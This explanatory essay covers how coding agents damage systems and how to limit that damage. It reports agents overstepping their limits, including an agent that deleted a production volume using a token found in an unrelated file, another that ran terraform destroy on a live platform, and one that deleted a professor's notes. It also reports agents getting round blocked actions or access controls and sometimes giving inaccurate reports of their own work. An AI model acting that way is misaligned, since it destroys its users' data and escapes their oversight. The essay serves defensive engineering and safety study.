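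Models may perform much worse on a company's own work than a time horizon suggests. With a 27-hour horizon and a constant failure rate, the model would complete about 93% of three-hour tasks. OpenAI estimated a success rate of only 46% on its own research tasks of about that length. The models, tasks and methods all differed, so the gap has no single explanation, but it is a reason not to apply a horizon from one kind of work to another.

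The horizon is good evidence that agents can attempt much longer tasks than they could a year ago. But it does not distinguish a failed run that leaves an unfinished file from one that deletes a database.

### Two studies of failures in ordinary use

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyzed 20,574 sessions in 1,639 code repositories. The developers had published their chat logs or agreed to public logging. A language model searched each session for moments when a developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done. A second pass cut the 29,896 candidates to 16,118 episodes by removing those that lacked evidence. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

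The most common problem was breaking an explicit instruction, which the agent did in 38% of episodes. It misread what the developer wanted in 27% and wrote faulty code in 18%. (An episode could have more than one problem.) In 90.5% of episodes, the only harm was wasted effort and lost trust. Another 8.4% involved damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes, or 0.07%, involved damage that was hard to reverse. In one of those 11, an agent changed a login system and destroyed existing users' accounts.

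The severity figures are less certain than they look. In a sample of 100 episodes, the model's severity label matched the experts' agreed label only 64% of the time, and the experts had initially agreed with each other on 71%. When the researchers repeated the process on 500 sessions with a different model, the share of hard-to-reverse damage stayed below 2%. This supports the conclusion that such damage is rare among these episodes, but the true number of cases could still be far higher than 11.

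The study by Tang and colleagues probably understates how often agents correct themselves, because it counted only errors that drew an objection. That leaves out most of the errors that an agent fixed before the developer noticed. In the study, 9.3% of episodes had a visible resolution, and the agent had corrected itself without prompting in 3% of those. Duan and colleagues counted every error in a run and found that agents repaired about half of them.

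Al Hasan and Biswas collected 16,586 issues, which are public reports of bugs and other problems, from the GitHub pages of 13 AI coding tools and models. Three language models narrowed these to 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as safety failures. They rated 176 as high severity, meaning severe but recoverable with a lot of manual work, and 150 as critical, meaning immediate and irreversible harm. Together, these make up 60% of the confirmed failures.

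Instruction violations were again the most common problem, at 40% of incidents. Destructive operations accounted for 24%, and 18% involved agents getting around access controls. Users reported data loss in 170 incidents and direct financial loss in 48, including the one with the oversized Azure database. More than 65% of incidents occurred while agents were fixing bugs or setting up and configuring systems.

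Serious harm appears in 60% of cases in one study, while hard-to-reverse damage appears in fewer than one in a thousand in the other. Most of this difference probably comes from how each study collected its cases. Tang and colleagues count an episode when a developer types "no, I meant the other button", but few people would file a public complaint about that. Suppose agents make 10,000 mistakes, of which 100 are severe. If users report 30% of the severe mistakes and 0.2% of the others, they will file 30 reports of severe mistakes and about 20 of minor ones. About 60% of the reports will then describe severe mistakes, although only 1% of all the mistakes were severe.

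Differences in how the studies selected and rated cases widened the gap. Al Hasan and Biswas excluded ordinary bugs that had no effect on operations, which removed many minor cases. When rating cases, they also considered the work of repair, while Tang and colleagues considered mainly whether the damage was easy to reverse.

Neither study gives a rate of harm per task. To calculate one, researchers would need to know how many tasks agents were given and check for harm after each one. Al Hasan and Biswas do not know how many tasks the users of these tools gave their agents, and they state that their data cannot be used to calculate failure probabilities. For the same reason, the large share of incidents in bug fixing does not show that it is riskier than other work. People may use agents for bug fixing more than for anything else.

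Tang and colleagues' logs contain 11 cases of damage that is hard to reverse, or about one per 1,900 sessions. This rate is not a reliable estimate of the risk per task, because a session may contain several tasks or part of one, and the logs come from developers who chose to make them public. The count also misses harm that nobody mentioned in the chat, such as a bill that arrives six months later.

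The two studies still help in deciding what to test. Both suggest that a trial should include explicit prohibitions, and the incident reports suggest including configuration work and commands that delete things.

### Estimating a failure rate from trial runs

A team that wants a failure rate for its own work has to measure it. It should choose a varied set of tasks like those it plans to delegate and decide beforehand what counts as a failure. It can then run the agent on a copy of the system. After each run, someone should inspect the files and databases directly, because the agent's report may be wrong, and restore the copy before the next run. It helps to count harmful failures separately from tasks that the agent merely left unfinished.

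Suppose the agent fails 2 of 20 tasks. The observed failure rate is 10%, but a sample this small leaves a wide range of possible true rates. The Wilson interval, which Tang and colleagues used for their accuracy checks, gives a reasonable range for small samples. If f is the observed failure rate, n the number of runs and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the ends of the interval are

(f + z²/2n ± z√(f(1 − f)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

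For 2 failures in 20, this gives an interval from 2.8% to 30.1%. If the team repeated the whole trial many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true failure rate.

When a test produces no failures, the compounding formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate. An agent with a true failure rate r gets through n runs without a failure with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 2.5%, the usual cut-off at each end of a 95% interval, gives a limit of r = 1 − 0.025^(1/n). Pakhomov and colleagues used this kind of limit when they tested whether their software restored saved states correctly. On one benchmark it succeeded in 20 of 20 checks, which shows only that the true success rate was probably at least 83.2%. On the other it succeeded in 200 of 200, which raises the lower limit to 98.2%.

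| Runs | Highest plausible failure rate if none fail | Range if one run in ten fails |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16.8% | 2.8% to 30.1% |
| 50 | 7.1% | 4.3% to 21.4% |
| 100 | 3.6% | 5.5% to 17.4% |
| 200 | 1.8% | 6.6% to 14.9% |

The uncertainty grows when the agent has to succeed repeatedly. With 2 failures in 20, the best estimate of the chance of eight successes in a row is 43%, but the ends of the interval give 80% and 6%.

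These intervals assume that the runs are independent. Twenty runs of one task show only how consistently the agent does that task. A team that runs five tasks four times each should treat its sample size as closer to five than to twenty. Tasks from a single project are also likely to resemble one another. In Tang and colleagues' data, a session had problems 52% of the time if the previous session in the same repository did, and 34% of the time if it did not. The team should repeat the trial when the model, the harness or the kind of work changes, because the interval covers only chance variation under the conditions of the trial.

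Most trials are too small to rule out rare disasters. To show with the same confidence that an agent destroys data in fewer than one run in a thousand, a team would need about 3,700 independent runs without a single case. Most teams can't run that many, so they will have to guard against destructive errors mainly by limiting what the agent can change.

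## Limiting what a mistaken agent can change

A limit on what an agent can change is useful only if it holds when the agent is wrong. An instruction to leave the live files alone doesn't hold then, as in the case of the 48,218 deleted files. An agent without permission to write to the live files can't damage them, even if it mistakes them for a copy.

Written instructions can also fail when the agent's information is correct, because they are text in the model's context and the model may not follow them. Jer Crane, whose company lost its database to an agent in April 2026, calls such instructions "advisory, not enforcing". Enforcement has to come from something the model's output cannot override, such as the harness, the operating system or the service that receives the request. Instructions are still worth writing, since they take little effort and probably prevent some mistakes, but they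 should not be the only protection for important data.

### The PocketOS deletion

Crane's company, PocketOS, makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its live database was on Railway, a cloud provider that keeps each database on a virtual disk called a volume. Crane described the loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, about 30 hours after it happened.

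On Friday 24 April, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment when it found a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for a token that would let it delete the volume and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane's team had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes.

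The agent then sent Railway one request containing the token, the command `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier. Railway's service carried out the command at once, without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database, and its backups disappeared with it. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

The newest backup that Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

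When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume. An agent's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with the command, which Crane and Railway both published. The command identifies the volume by a string of letters and digits and does not mention an environment. If the agent had the wrong volume in mind, nothing in the request would have made Railway's service reject it.

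The agent also quoted a rule it said it had broken, which forbids destructive Git commands unless the user asks for them. Deleting a volume is not a Git command, so the rule did not literally apply. People who write prohibitions have to anticipate each kind of damage, but a credential without permission to delete anything would have blocked this deletion even though nobody had foreseen it.

### Railway's account and its changes

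In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirmed the main events but disagreed with Crane about tokens and backups.

Crane had written that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything. Abdelwahab replied that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, one project or one environment. The token in this case had the broadest scope, access to the whole account, and Abdelwahab conceded that the process for creating tokens had not made the choice obvious.

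Both were partly right. Railway's technical documentation, *Public API*, describes tokens that differ in which resources they can reach but not in which operations they allow. (Apps that people log in to through Railway can get more specific permissions.) A token for one environment therefore seems to allow deletions there. The PocketOS token was for managing the domains of the company's services, so it may have needed access to production anyway. If so, even the narrowest suitable token could have deleted the production volume.

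Crane relied on Railway's documentation about backups, which warned before the incident that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab wrote that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, the website where customers manage their services, and that Railway keeps separate copies at another site in case of hardware failure or natural disaster. He did not say which copy the company used to restore the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane's announcement of the recovery on 27 April, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the recovery took Railway two days. During that time, Crane could not tell whether the data still existed.

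Eight months before the incident, Railway (2025) had announced a way to recover deleted volumes. Customers who deleted a volume through the dashboard had 48 hours to recover it before the deletion became final, but the agent's request used an older route that skipped this delay. Railway's most important change, described in its *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, was to extend the delay to that route. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to reconsider how customers choose a token's level of access.

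### Credentials, accounts and sandboxes

A narrow credential limits what a mistaken agent can change because the service allows only the actions the token permits. Railway's login guide for agents recommends the narrowest token that will do the job. An agent can also connect through the user's browser, where the user chooses which projects to share. Access tokens issued through Railway's login for outside apps expire after an hour.

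Expiry protects mainly against forgotten credentials. If the PocketOS token had lasted an hour, it would probably have been useless by the time the agent found it. But a short lifetime does not restrain an agent that holds a valid token, since the deletion took only nine seconds. Some apps also receive a refresh token, which they can exchange for new access tokens, so their access may last much longer than an hour.

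Narrow credentials take work to maintain because somebody has to determine which permissions each job needs. If the agent lacks one, it cannot continue and may search for a more powerful credential. An old token on the same machine can then give it the access that the narrow credential was meant to deny. Changing people's access may not affect those tokens. According to Railway's *Access groups*, a setting that hides projects from some members of a workspace does not change what the workspace's tokens can reach.

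A separate account isolates production better than a separate environment does. PocketOS had separate environments, but a single token reached both. With two accounts, even the broadest staging token could not affect production. However, the second account has to be configured, paid for and kept similar to the first, and a person or program has to carry approved changes across. The separation also fails if someone leaves a production token where the agent can find it, and PocketOS's domain token might have been in the same file even with two accounts.

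A sandbox is an enclosed space for running the agent's commands, where the operating system or the harness limits which folders they can open and which network addresses they can contact. In the PocketOS case, a sandbox could have hidden the file with the token or blocked the connection to Railway. But an agent often has good reason to install a library or query a service, and someone must allow each of these in advance. A blocked command can also leave the agent working from a false premise if it returns no clear error, as one reader suspected had happened with Gemini CLI's missing folder.

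A sandbox cannot protect files outside it if something inside it gives access to them. In the case InternetUA reported, the "mirror" that the agent's script deleted resembled a sandbox, but its junctions linked to the developer's working files. If the script had run on a virtual machine that held copies and had no connection to the developer's disk, it could not have deleted the originals.

Some services instead offer agents a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab describes Railway's MCP server, an interface through which agents manage Railway projects, and argues that an agent limited to predefined tools cannot "go rogue". A fixed set prevents agents from running commands that the designers left out, but an agent that confuses staging with production can still use a permitted tool in the wrong environment.

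### Delays, locks and spending limits

With delayed deletion, the service hides the data or takes it out of use but does not erase it until a set period has passed. The agent can keep working in the meantime. The owner pays for a little extra storage, and data that should be erased quickly, such as a customer's personal details, stays longer.

The delay helps only if somebody notices in time. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but a small company that loses a rarely used archive at six on a Friday evening may not discover it until nine on Monday, 63 hours later. The delay must also cover every way of destroying the data. In May 2026, after Railway's change, a customer replaced a database volume by accident and asked for help on the company's forum. In the thread, *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026), the customer learned that a deleted volume could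 be restored within 48 hours, but that there was "no path forward" if they had wiped it instead. Abdelwahab had written that the PocketOS problem "can't happen moving forward". That may be true if an agent repeats the same request, but it can also empty a volume or a table without deleting it.

Deletion protection is a setting that makes a service reject every request to delete a particular resource. It rarely gets in the way, since few teams need to delete their production database. However, the credential that can delete the resource can often turn off the protection too. An agent that treats the rejection as another fault to fix may turn off the protection and then delete the resource, so the permission to turn it off should belong to a different credential.

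Crane similarly proposes that destructive operations should require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete. The examples include typing the volume's name and approving a message sent by text or email. An agent could easily type the name, so the message is safer, provided the agent cannot access the phone or mailbox that receives it.

Spending limits address losses like those from the oversized Azure database. It cost about $12.50 a day, so a hard limit of $100 would have stopped it after eight days instead of six months. Many cloud budgets, however, only send a warning, which somebody has to read. A hard limit may shut down a live service during a busy week, so it is better suited to an account used only for trials. Neither a spending limit nor a limit on the number of requests would have helped PocketOS, because deleting a volume costs nothing and the agent needed only one request.

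### Backups that the agent cannot reach

In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, lost files in much the same way as Crane, but recovery was easier. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reports that he had asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes. He returned from lunch to a message in which Claude admitted deleting his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law. According to Al Watan's *Claude يحذف منهج أستاذ جامعي* (2026), the agent had found one incorrect page reference and made no corrections.

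PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły* (2026) translates the agent's message as saying that the files could not be restored. Al Watan reports that the agent also suggested trying Dropbox, the file-storage service, so it may have meant only that it could not restore them itself. Baude recovered everything from Dropbox.

Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, notes that nobody has disclosed which Claude model or interface Baude used, so the cause of the deletion is unknown. The recovery did not depend on the cause, because Dropbox keeps earlier versions of files on its own servers, and Cross describes this history as out of Claude's reach. An ordinary synchronised folder would not have protected the files, because it copies deletions as well as edits to every device.

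Baude's agent had far more access than it needed, since renumbering one set of notes does not require permission to delete a syllabus. The backup made up for that mistake. A copy also saved PocketOS, but while Baude could look for his files himself, Crane did not know whether a copy existed and depended on Railway's staff to find it.

Railway's current guide *Back Up and Restore Postgres* shows what a database needs for the same protection. It describes three kinds of copy for Postgres, a widely used database program. Volume backups are scheduled snapshots. Daily ones are kept for six days and monthly ones for three months, but wiping the volume still deletes them all. Point-in-time recovery continuously saves a log of changes, so the owner can restore the database to any moment in roughly the past four weeks, but no earlier than when they turned it on. A logical dump is a complete export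 to a file, which the owner can store anywhere. The guide advises using all three and warns that only dumps stored elsewhere survive the deletion of the volume or project.

At Railway's price of 1.5 cents per gigabyte a month, storing two weeks of daily 10-gigabyte dumps costs about $2.10 a month. Setting up and testing the dumps is a greater burden. The guide recommends regularly restoring a dump into a scratch database and recording how long this takes and how old the dump is. The age matters because anything entered after the last dump is lost. A business that makes daily dumps could lose up to a day of bookings, whereas PocketOS was missing three months of them until Railway recovered the data.

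Small setup choices can leave a supposedly independent backup within an agent's reach. The guide's instructions create storage for the dumps inside the customer's own Railway project, although the guide mentions outside providers as an alternative. A token with access to the whole account could probably reach that storage too. It is safer to use another provider and keep the password for deleting old dumps off the agent's machine. Some services build in this separation. Google Cloud's *About backups* describes copies kept in a "vault" apart from the original volume, with an option to prevent anyone from deleting them.

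### Which control would have saved PocketOS

The controls would have acted at different points in the sequence, and some only under certain conditions.

| Control | Point at which it acts | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox limited to the task's own files | The agent searches for a token | It finds none and cannot send the request |
| Separate production account, with its tokens kept off the machine | The agent searches for a token | Any token it finds has no power over production |
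| Token limited to staging | The agent sends the request | Railway refuses to delete a production volume |
| Deletion protection | The agent sends the request | Railway refuses, unless the same token can remove the lock |
| 48-hour delay | Railway carries out the request | The site goes down, but Crane can restore the volume |
| Daily dump with another provider | Crane starts the recovery | PocketOS loses at most a day of data |
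| Spending limit | None | No effect |

The delay is the control most likely to have prevented the loss on its own. It would have worked even though Crane did not know what the token could do, and whether or not the agent was right about the volume. Crane noticed the deletion within minutes, well within the 48-hour delay. Railway had already built the delay and only needed to apply it to one more route, which it did the following week.

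Customers cannot add a delay to a provider's service, however. The best measure within Crane's control was to keep the token off the machine where the agent worked, which would have stopped the sequence before any request reached Railway. But Crane would have had to know that the token was there and that it was dangerous. Storing a database dump with another provider required no such knowledge, so it is the better safeguard against future mistakes, which may not involve a token.

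### Limits that people switch off

Tight limits reduce the work an agent can finish. An agent without network access can't install a library it needs, and one that must wait for permission may sit idle until its user returns. People who adopted an agent to save time therefore have a reason to loosen these limits or turn them off.

The best evidence is about permission prompts, in which the harness asks the user to approve an action before running it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users of Claude Code let it run without any prompts in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises with experience. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so the rise does not show that they are careless. Some have apparently moved from approving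 each step to watching the run. But interrupting would not have helped Baude, who was at lunch, or Crane, who would have had only nine seconds to do it.

Users who keep the prompts may not get much protection from them. Research cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* found that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) draws on studies of Android phones to argue that showing people a permission request does not ensure that they understand it. Requests from coding agents are harder to understand, because the user must judge both what a command will do and whether it belongs to the task.

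Anthropic has since replaced permission prompts as the default for individual and team subscribers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026, updated October) describes the replacement, an automated check that lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones. The 20% figure predates this change, so it probably understates how often agents now run without asking anyone. Anthropic reports that the check caught more dangerous commands in its tests than manual review did. That is plausible, because people pay less attention after many warnings, but the result doesn't show how the check compares with a credential that makes the command impossible.

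When the check blocks an action, Claude looks for another way to proceed. This lets work continue and is often harmless, but the PocketOS agent was also trying to get around an obstacle when it found the token. If only one way of reaching the production database is blocked, a persistent agent may find another.

Delayed deletion and outside backups avoid most of this conflict, because they do not interrupt the agent and users gain nothing by turning them off. Teams can apply them everywhere and keep outright refusals for a short list of actions, which should include those that no backup can reverse, such as emailing every customer, making a payment or publishing a password.

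## Checking premises before and after a change

Some jobs need the same permissions that make mistakes so harmful. An agent cannot delete unused servers, for example, without permission to delete servers. For this kind of work, the agent or its user has to find a false premise before the agent acts on it.

### The DataTalks.Club deletion

On 26 February 2026, Claude Code deleted the database, network and servers behind the course platform of DataTalks.Club, an online community that teaches data engineering and machine learning. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, described the loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* and added details in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

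Grigorev managed the platform with Terraform, which records existing resources in a state file. *Purpose of Terraform State*, by Terraform's maker HashiCorp, explains that this file links each item in the written description to a real object. For example, it might link a server called "foo" in the description to the machine with the identifier i-abcd1234. Before planning a change, Terraform looks up the current condition of every object in the file. It does not search the account for anything else, so if the file is missing, Terraform plans to create everything again. By default, the file is in the folder where someone runs Terraform.

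Grigorev wanted to move a second website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The agent advised him to create a separate Terraform project, but he added the site to the existing one to save $5 to $10 a month. He had recently changed computers and thought the state file was in online storage, but it was on his old computer. Without it, Terraform planned to create about a hundred resources instead of the five or six Grigorev expected. He had turned off permission prompts, so the agent was already carrying out the plan by the time he noticed the number. He stopped it after it had created some duplicates.

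He then asked the agent to find the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those. In the interview, he recalled telling it to leave production alone and to show him the list first. While it worked, he copied an archive containing the old state file to the new computer and pointed the agent to it, so it could compare the new resources with the old ones. He thought the cleanup had finished. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, where the old state file replaced the new one, so Terraform's record now listed the production platform.

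The agent had trouble deleting some of the duplicates and said it would run `terraform destroy`, which deletes every resource recorded in the state file. It reasoned that Terraform had created the duplicates, so Terraform could remove them more cleanly. But Terraform had also created the production resources and could remove those too. Grigorev found the agent's reasoning sensible and let the command run.

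The nightly snapshots disappeared along with the database. AWS's support staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see in his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table in the recovered database held 1,943,200 rows.

Both accounts are Grigorev's own. He reports the agent's words differently in each, but the order of events is the same. He and the agent relied on several false premises that night.

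| Moment | False premise | Held by | Check that would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first plan | The state file is in online storage | Grigorev | List the objects in the state file |
| The first apply | None of the infrastructure exists yet | The agent | Compare the hundred planned resources with the five or six expected |
| Handing over the archive | The cleanup has finished | Grigorev | Ask AWS which duplicates remain |
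| Unpacking the archive | The current state file is unchanged | Grigorev | List the objects in the state file again |
| Running the destroy command | Terraform manages only duplicates here | Grigorev and apparently the agent | Preview the deletions and look for the production database |
| Looking for a backup | Snapshots survive the deletion of their database | Grigorev | Read what deletion removes, and practise a restore |

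The preview of the deletions would have been the most useful check, because it would have shown the production database on the list even if nobody had suspected the archive.

### A procedure for risky changes

The following steps suit any change that could destroy something valuable. The examples show how they would have applied to Grigorev's cleanup.

1. **Name the premises.** Write down what has to be true for the action to be safe. Here, the state file must list only duplicates, and the credentials must belong to the intended account.
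2. **Verify them from a fresh source.** Ask AWS what exists now, instead of relying on earlier output or the agent's summary.
3. **Make a dry run.** The command `terraform plan -destroy -out=cleanup` lists the deletions and saves them in a file without deleting anything.
4. **Compare it with the expected change.** Check the number and names of the resources, and make sure that nothing from production appears.
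5. **Apply exactly the reviewed plan.** The command `terraform apply cleanup` carries out the saved list.
6. **Make a read-after-write check.** Confirm with AWS that the duplicates are gone, then load the course platform and query its database.
7. **Stop on a mismatch.** If any step gives an unexpected result, the agent should report it and wait.

A fresh source also needs to be independent of the premise in question. Terraform could not have revealed that its own state file was missing, but AWS could have listed the existing servers. Terraform has some protection against swapped files. According to HashiCorp's *terraform state push command*, each state file has a "lineage", which shows whether two files have a common origin, and a "serial" number that rises as the state changes. The command rejects an uploaded state file if its lineage differs from that of the file it would replace, or if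 its serial number is lower. Unpacking an archive bypasses the command, so Terraform did not make this comparison in Grigorev's case.

The comparison in step 4 works best when someone writes down the expected change beforehand. Grigorev noticed the hundred resources because he already had a number in mind. A program can also make some of these comparisons. For changes to access rights and networks, *TerraProbe* (2026) recommends requiring a machine-readable plan, rejecting any change without one, and holding for review any plan with "wildcard" permissions, which cover everything of a kind. A team could reject any plan that deletes its production database in the same way.

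Step 5 matters because the agent may carry out a different plan from the one a reviewer approved. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* explains that Terraform makes a new plan if it does not receive a saved one. With `-auto-approve`, it carries out the new plan at once. A saved plan is tied to the state it was made from, and HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* notes that applying one plan invalidates any others made from the same state. If Grigorev had approved a saved plan to delete the duplicates, and the agent had then replaced the state file, Terraform would probably have refused to apply the plan.

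Terraform treats a saved plan as already approved and applies it without asking for confirmation, so the harness has to make sure that somebody has reviewed it. Terraform also can't detect whether the credentials used to create the plan and those used to apply it give access to the same account.

A dry run may not reveal the agent's mistake if it lists the names of links instead of the files they point to. A preview of the script that deleted 48,218 live files might have listed only paths inside the disposable "mirror". A useful preview would have followed each link and printed the file's real location.

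After making a change, the agent should check both the intended effect and anything that should have stayed the same. Some services take a few seconds to show a change, so if it doesn't appear at first, the agent should check again before repeating the action.

Stopping may be the hardest step to enforce, for people as well as agents. Grigorev stopped the first apply when he saw the mismatch, but he began the cleanup before recovering the old state file, and the cleanup caused far more damage than the duplicates had.

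### Making changes safer to attempt

An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Marking invoice 812 as paid is idempotent, but charging a customer $1,200 is not, because doing it twice takes $2,400. A payment service can make charges idempotent by accepting a unique key with each request and ignoring a second request with the same key. An agent that never receives a reply can then safely retry with the same key.

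Other changes can be allowed only if the state hasn't changed since the agent last read it. Suppose an agent reads version 12 of a customer's record and a colleague then saves version 13. If the agent's update applies only to version 12, the database changes nothing and the agent has to read the record again. This prevents updates based on outdated information, but it doesn't prevent the agent from updating the wrong customer's record.

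In a staged rollout, the agent changes a small part of the system first. It might update one of 500 records, check the result, update ten more and then update the rest. This limits the damage from mistakes that a check can detect quickly. Staging doesn't help if the first item is the only production database.

An agent can prepare an undo step for each action in a sequence that may fail midway. For example, if it rents a server and then fails to connect a web address to it, it can undo the rental by cancelling the server. Database researchers call a sequence with such undo steps a saga. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that apply the idea to agents. SagaLLM writes the undo steps while planning the task and runs them in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS keeps a list of completed actions for a separate undo agent. Some actions can't be fully undone, such as sending an email, which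 the agent can only correct with a second email.

Undo steps can also rest on false premises. Grigorev's cleanup was meant to undo a failed change, and it needed the same checks as any other deletion.

### Experiments on retries and rollback

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a service makes a change but its reply gets lost. The agent sees an error even though, for example, the customer has already paid. The researchers ran each task once normally and once with a fault, and measured recovery only on tasks the agent had completed without the fault. This separates the ability to recover from the ability to do the task.

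Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 completed 79% of the normal runs. When the reply got lost and the software retried, they recovered in 21% of cases. Retrying duplicated a change in 66% of Gemini's runs and 51% of GLM's. Attaching idempotency keys raised recovery to 33%, which was not a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons, but only three of the twelve tasks used a service that recognised the keys. When the researchers added support for the keys to all twelve, recovery rose to 97% and the duplicates disappeared.

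The best response also depended on when the fault occurred. The researchers compared three moments on four of the tasks.

| Time of the fault | Simple retry | Retry with a key | Check, then retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, before the reply | 43% | 46% | 75% |

All the successes after a half-finished change came from one of the four tasks, in which the check showed that a new service already existed, so the agent could move on to the next step. In the other three, the obstacles were a leftover lock file, a partial upload that the check could not detect, and a half-created database table. An agent may therefore need a specific repair procedure as well as an accurate view of the damage. The study used simulated services and only four tasks, and the researchers added the "check, then retry" method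 after the main experiment. But the advantage of checking after a lost reply is large and easy to explain, since the check shows whether a retry is necessary.

Another approach is to hold back all of an agent's changes until the task is complete. Databases do this with transactions, which are groups of changes that take effect either all together or not at all. Chen, Dong and colleagues built a similar system for agents in *Cordon* (2026). File edits go into a temporary copy, and messages and other external actions wait in an outbox. The system then examines them together and either releases or discards them all.

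The researchers tested Cordon on 45 workflows designed to end in a forbidden effect, such as sending a secret to a chat channel after several harmless-looking steps. Cordon stopped all 45 before the effect occurred, while versions of existing defences that examine one step or output at a time stopped 14. Discarding the changes took a median of 4 milliseconds. Cordon's advantage may be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers built the versions of existing defences themselves and chose workflows in which the danger emerges over several steps.

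Cordon checks for breaches of policy and authority, so it could approve an action that rests on a false premise but breaks no rule. Holding the actions back would still give a person time to see the full list. The method suits file edits better than cloud work, where an agent may need a real server's address before it can take the next step. Once Cordon releases an external action, it can record the action but not undo it.

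After any rollback, the agent's context has to match the restored system. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) points out that an agent may still remember changes that the rollback removed. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the context and the system together, and keeps a separate note of the failed attempt so the agent can avoid repeating it.

Few agents have such tools. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep information over time, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. None reported how often recovery from corrupted information succeeded or what resources it required.

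### What a human reviewer needs to see

A person can catch a false premise only if the request for approval reveals it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in products show a raw command on a single line. In Grigorev's case, that line would have been `terraform destroy`, which he had already seen and accepted. A better prompt would have shown that the command would delete the production database and its snapshots.

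*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found uninformative approval prompts in 31 of them. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the command runs whatever code the file contains. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking for approval.

For a risky change, the reviewer needs to see the exact targets, the environment they belong to, and what will happen to each one. *Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends showing whether the action is reversible. The prompt should show the evidence for the agent's premises and when the agent collected it.

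People may pay little attention to even a good prompt after seeing many harmless ones. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. The high approval rate alone does not show carelessness, since most commands are safe and people may reject plans as a matter of taste. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful in a test environment than they would be with their own data.

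Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not seem to be much more careful with approval prompts. In the survey of 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most of an agent's code said they often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents did so more often than those who had not. But developers who inspected diffs were more careful with destructive commands and changes to production settings. This is only a correlation in self-reported data, but it is consistent with the idea that people review better when they can see the effect of a change.

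People did much better than Anthropic's testers in an experiment with plainer requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of the 18 actions it proposed went beyond the task, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. People who reviewed every action individually blocked 60% of the seven. They may have done better because they read descriptions in everyday language, saw few prompts and met unwanted actions often.

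Yan also tested whether people do better when they set rules in advance. For each of four kinds of action, participants could choose to allow it, forbid it or be asked each time. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked only 40% of unwanted actions. Rules protect best when they settle the decision in advance, as a ban on deleting production databases would.

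### Automatic reviewers

By default, Claude Code now has a second language model review risky actions instead of prompting the user. In Anthropic's experiment, this reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for OpenAI's reviewer, which blocked 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent went too far. It approved 99.1% of the real requests it received, so it seldom interrupted work.

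These reviewers do worse when the command is ordinary but the target is wrong. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave three coding agents 128 tasks such as deleting old files and cancelling jobs. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but did not say whose. The agent should have deleted only the user's own files, but it proposed deleting a colleague's, and the reviewer approved. Across the tasks, the reviewers approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions for Claude Code, 78 of 84 for Codex and 28 of 35 for Alibaba's Qwen Code.

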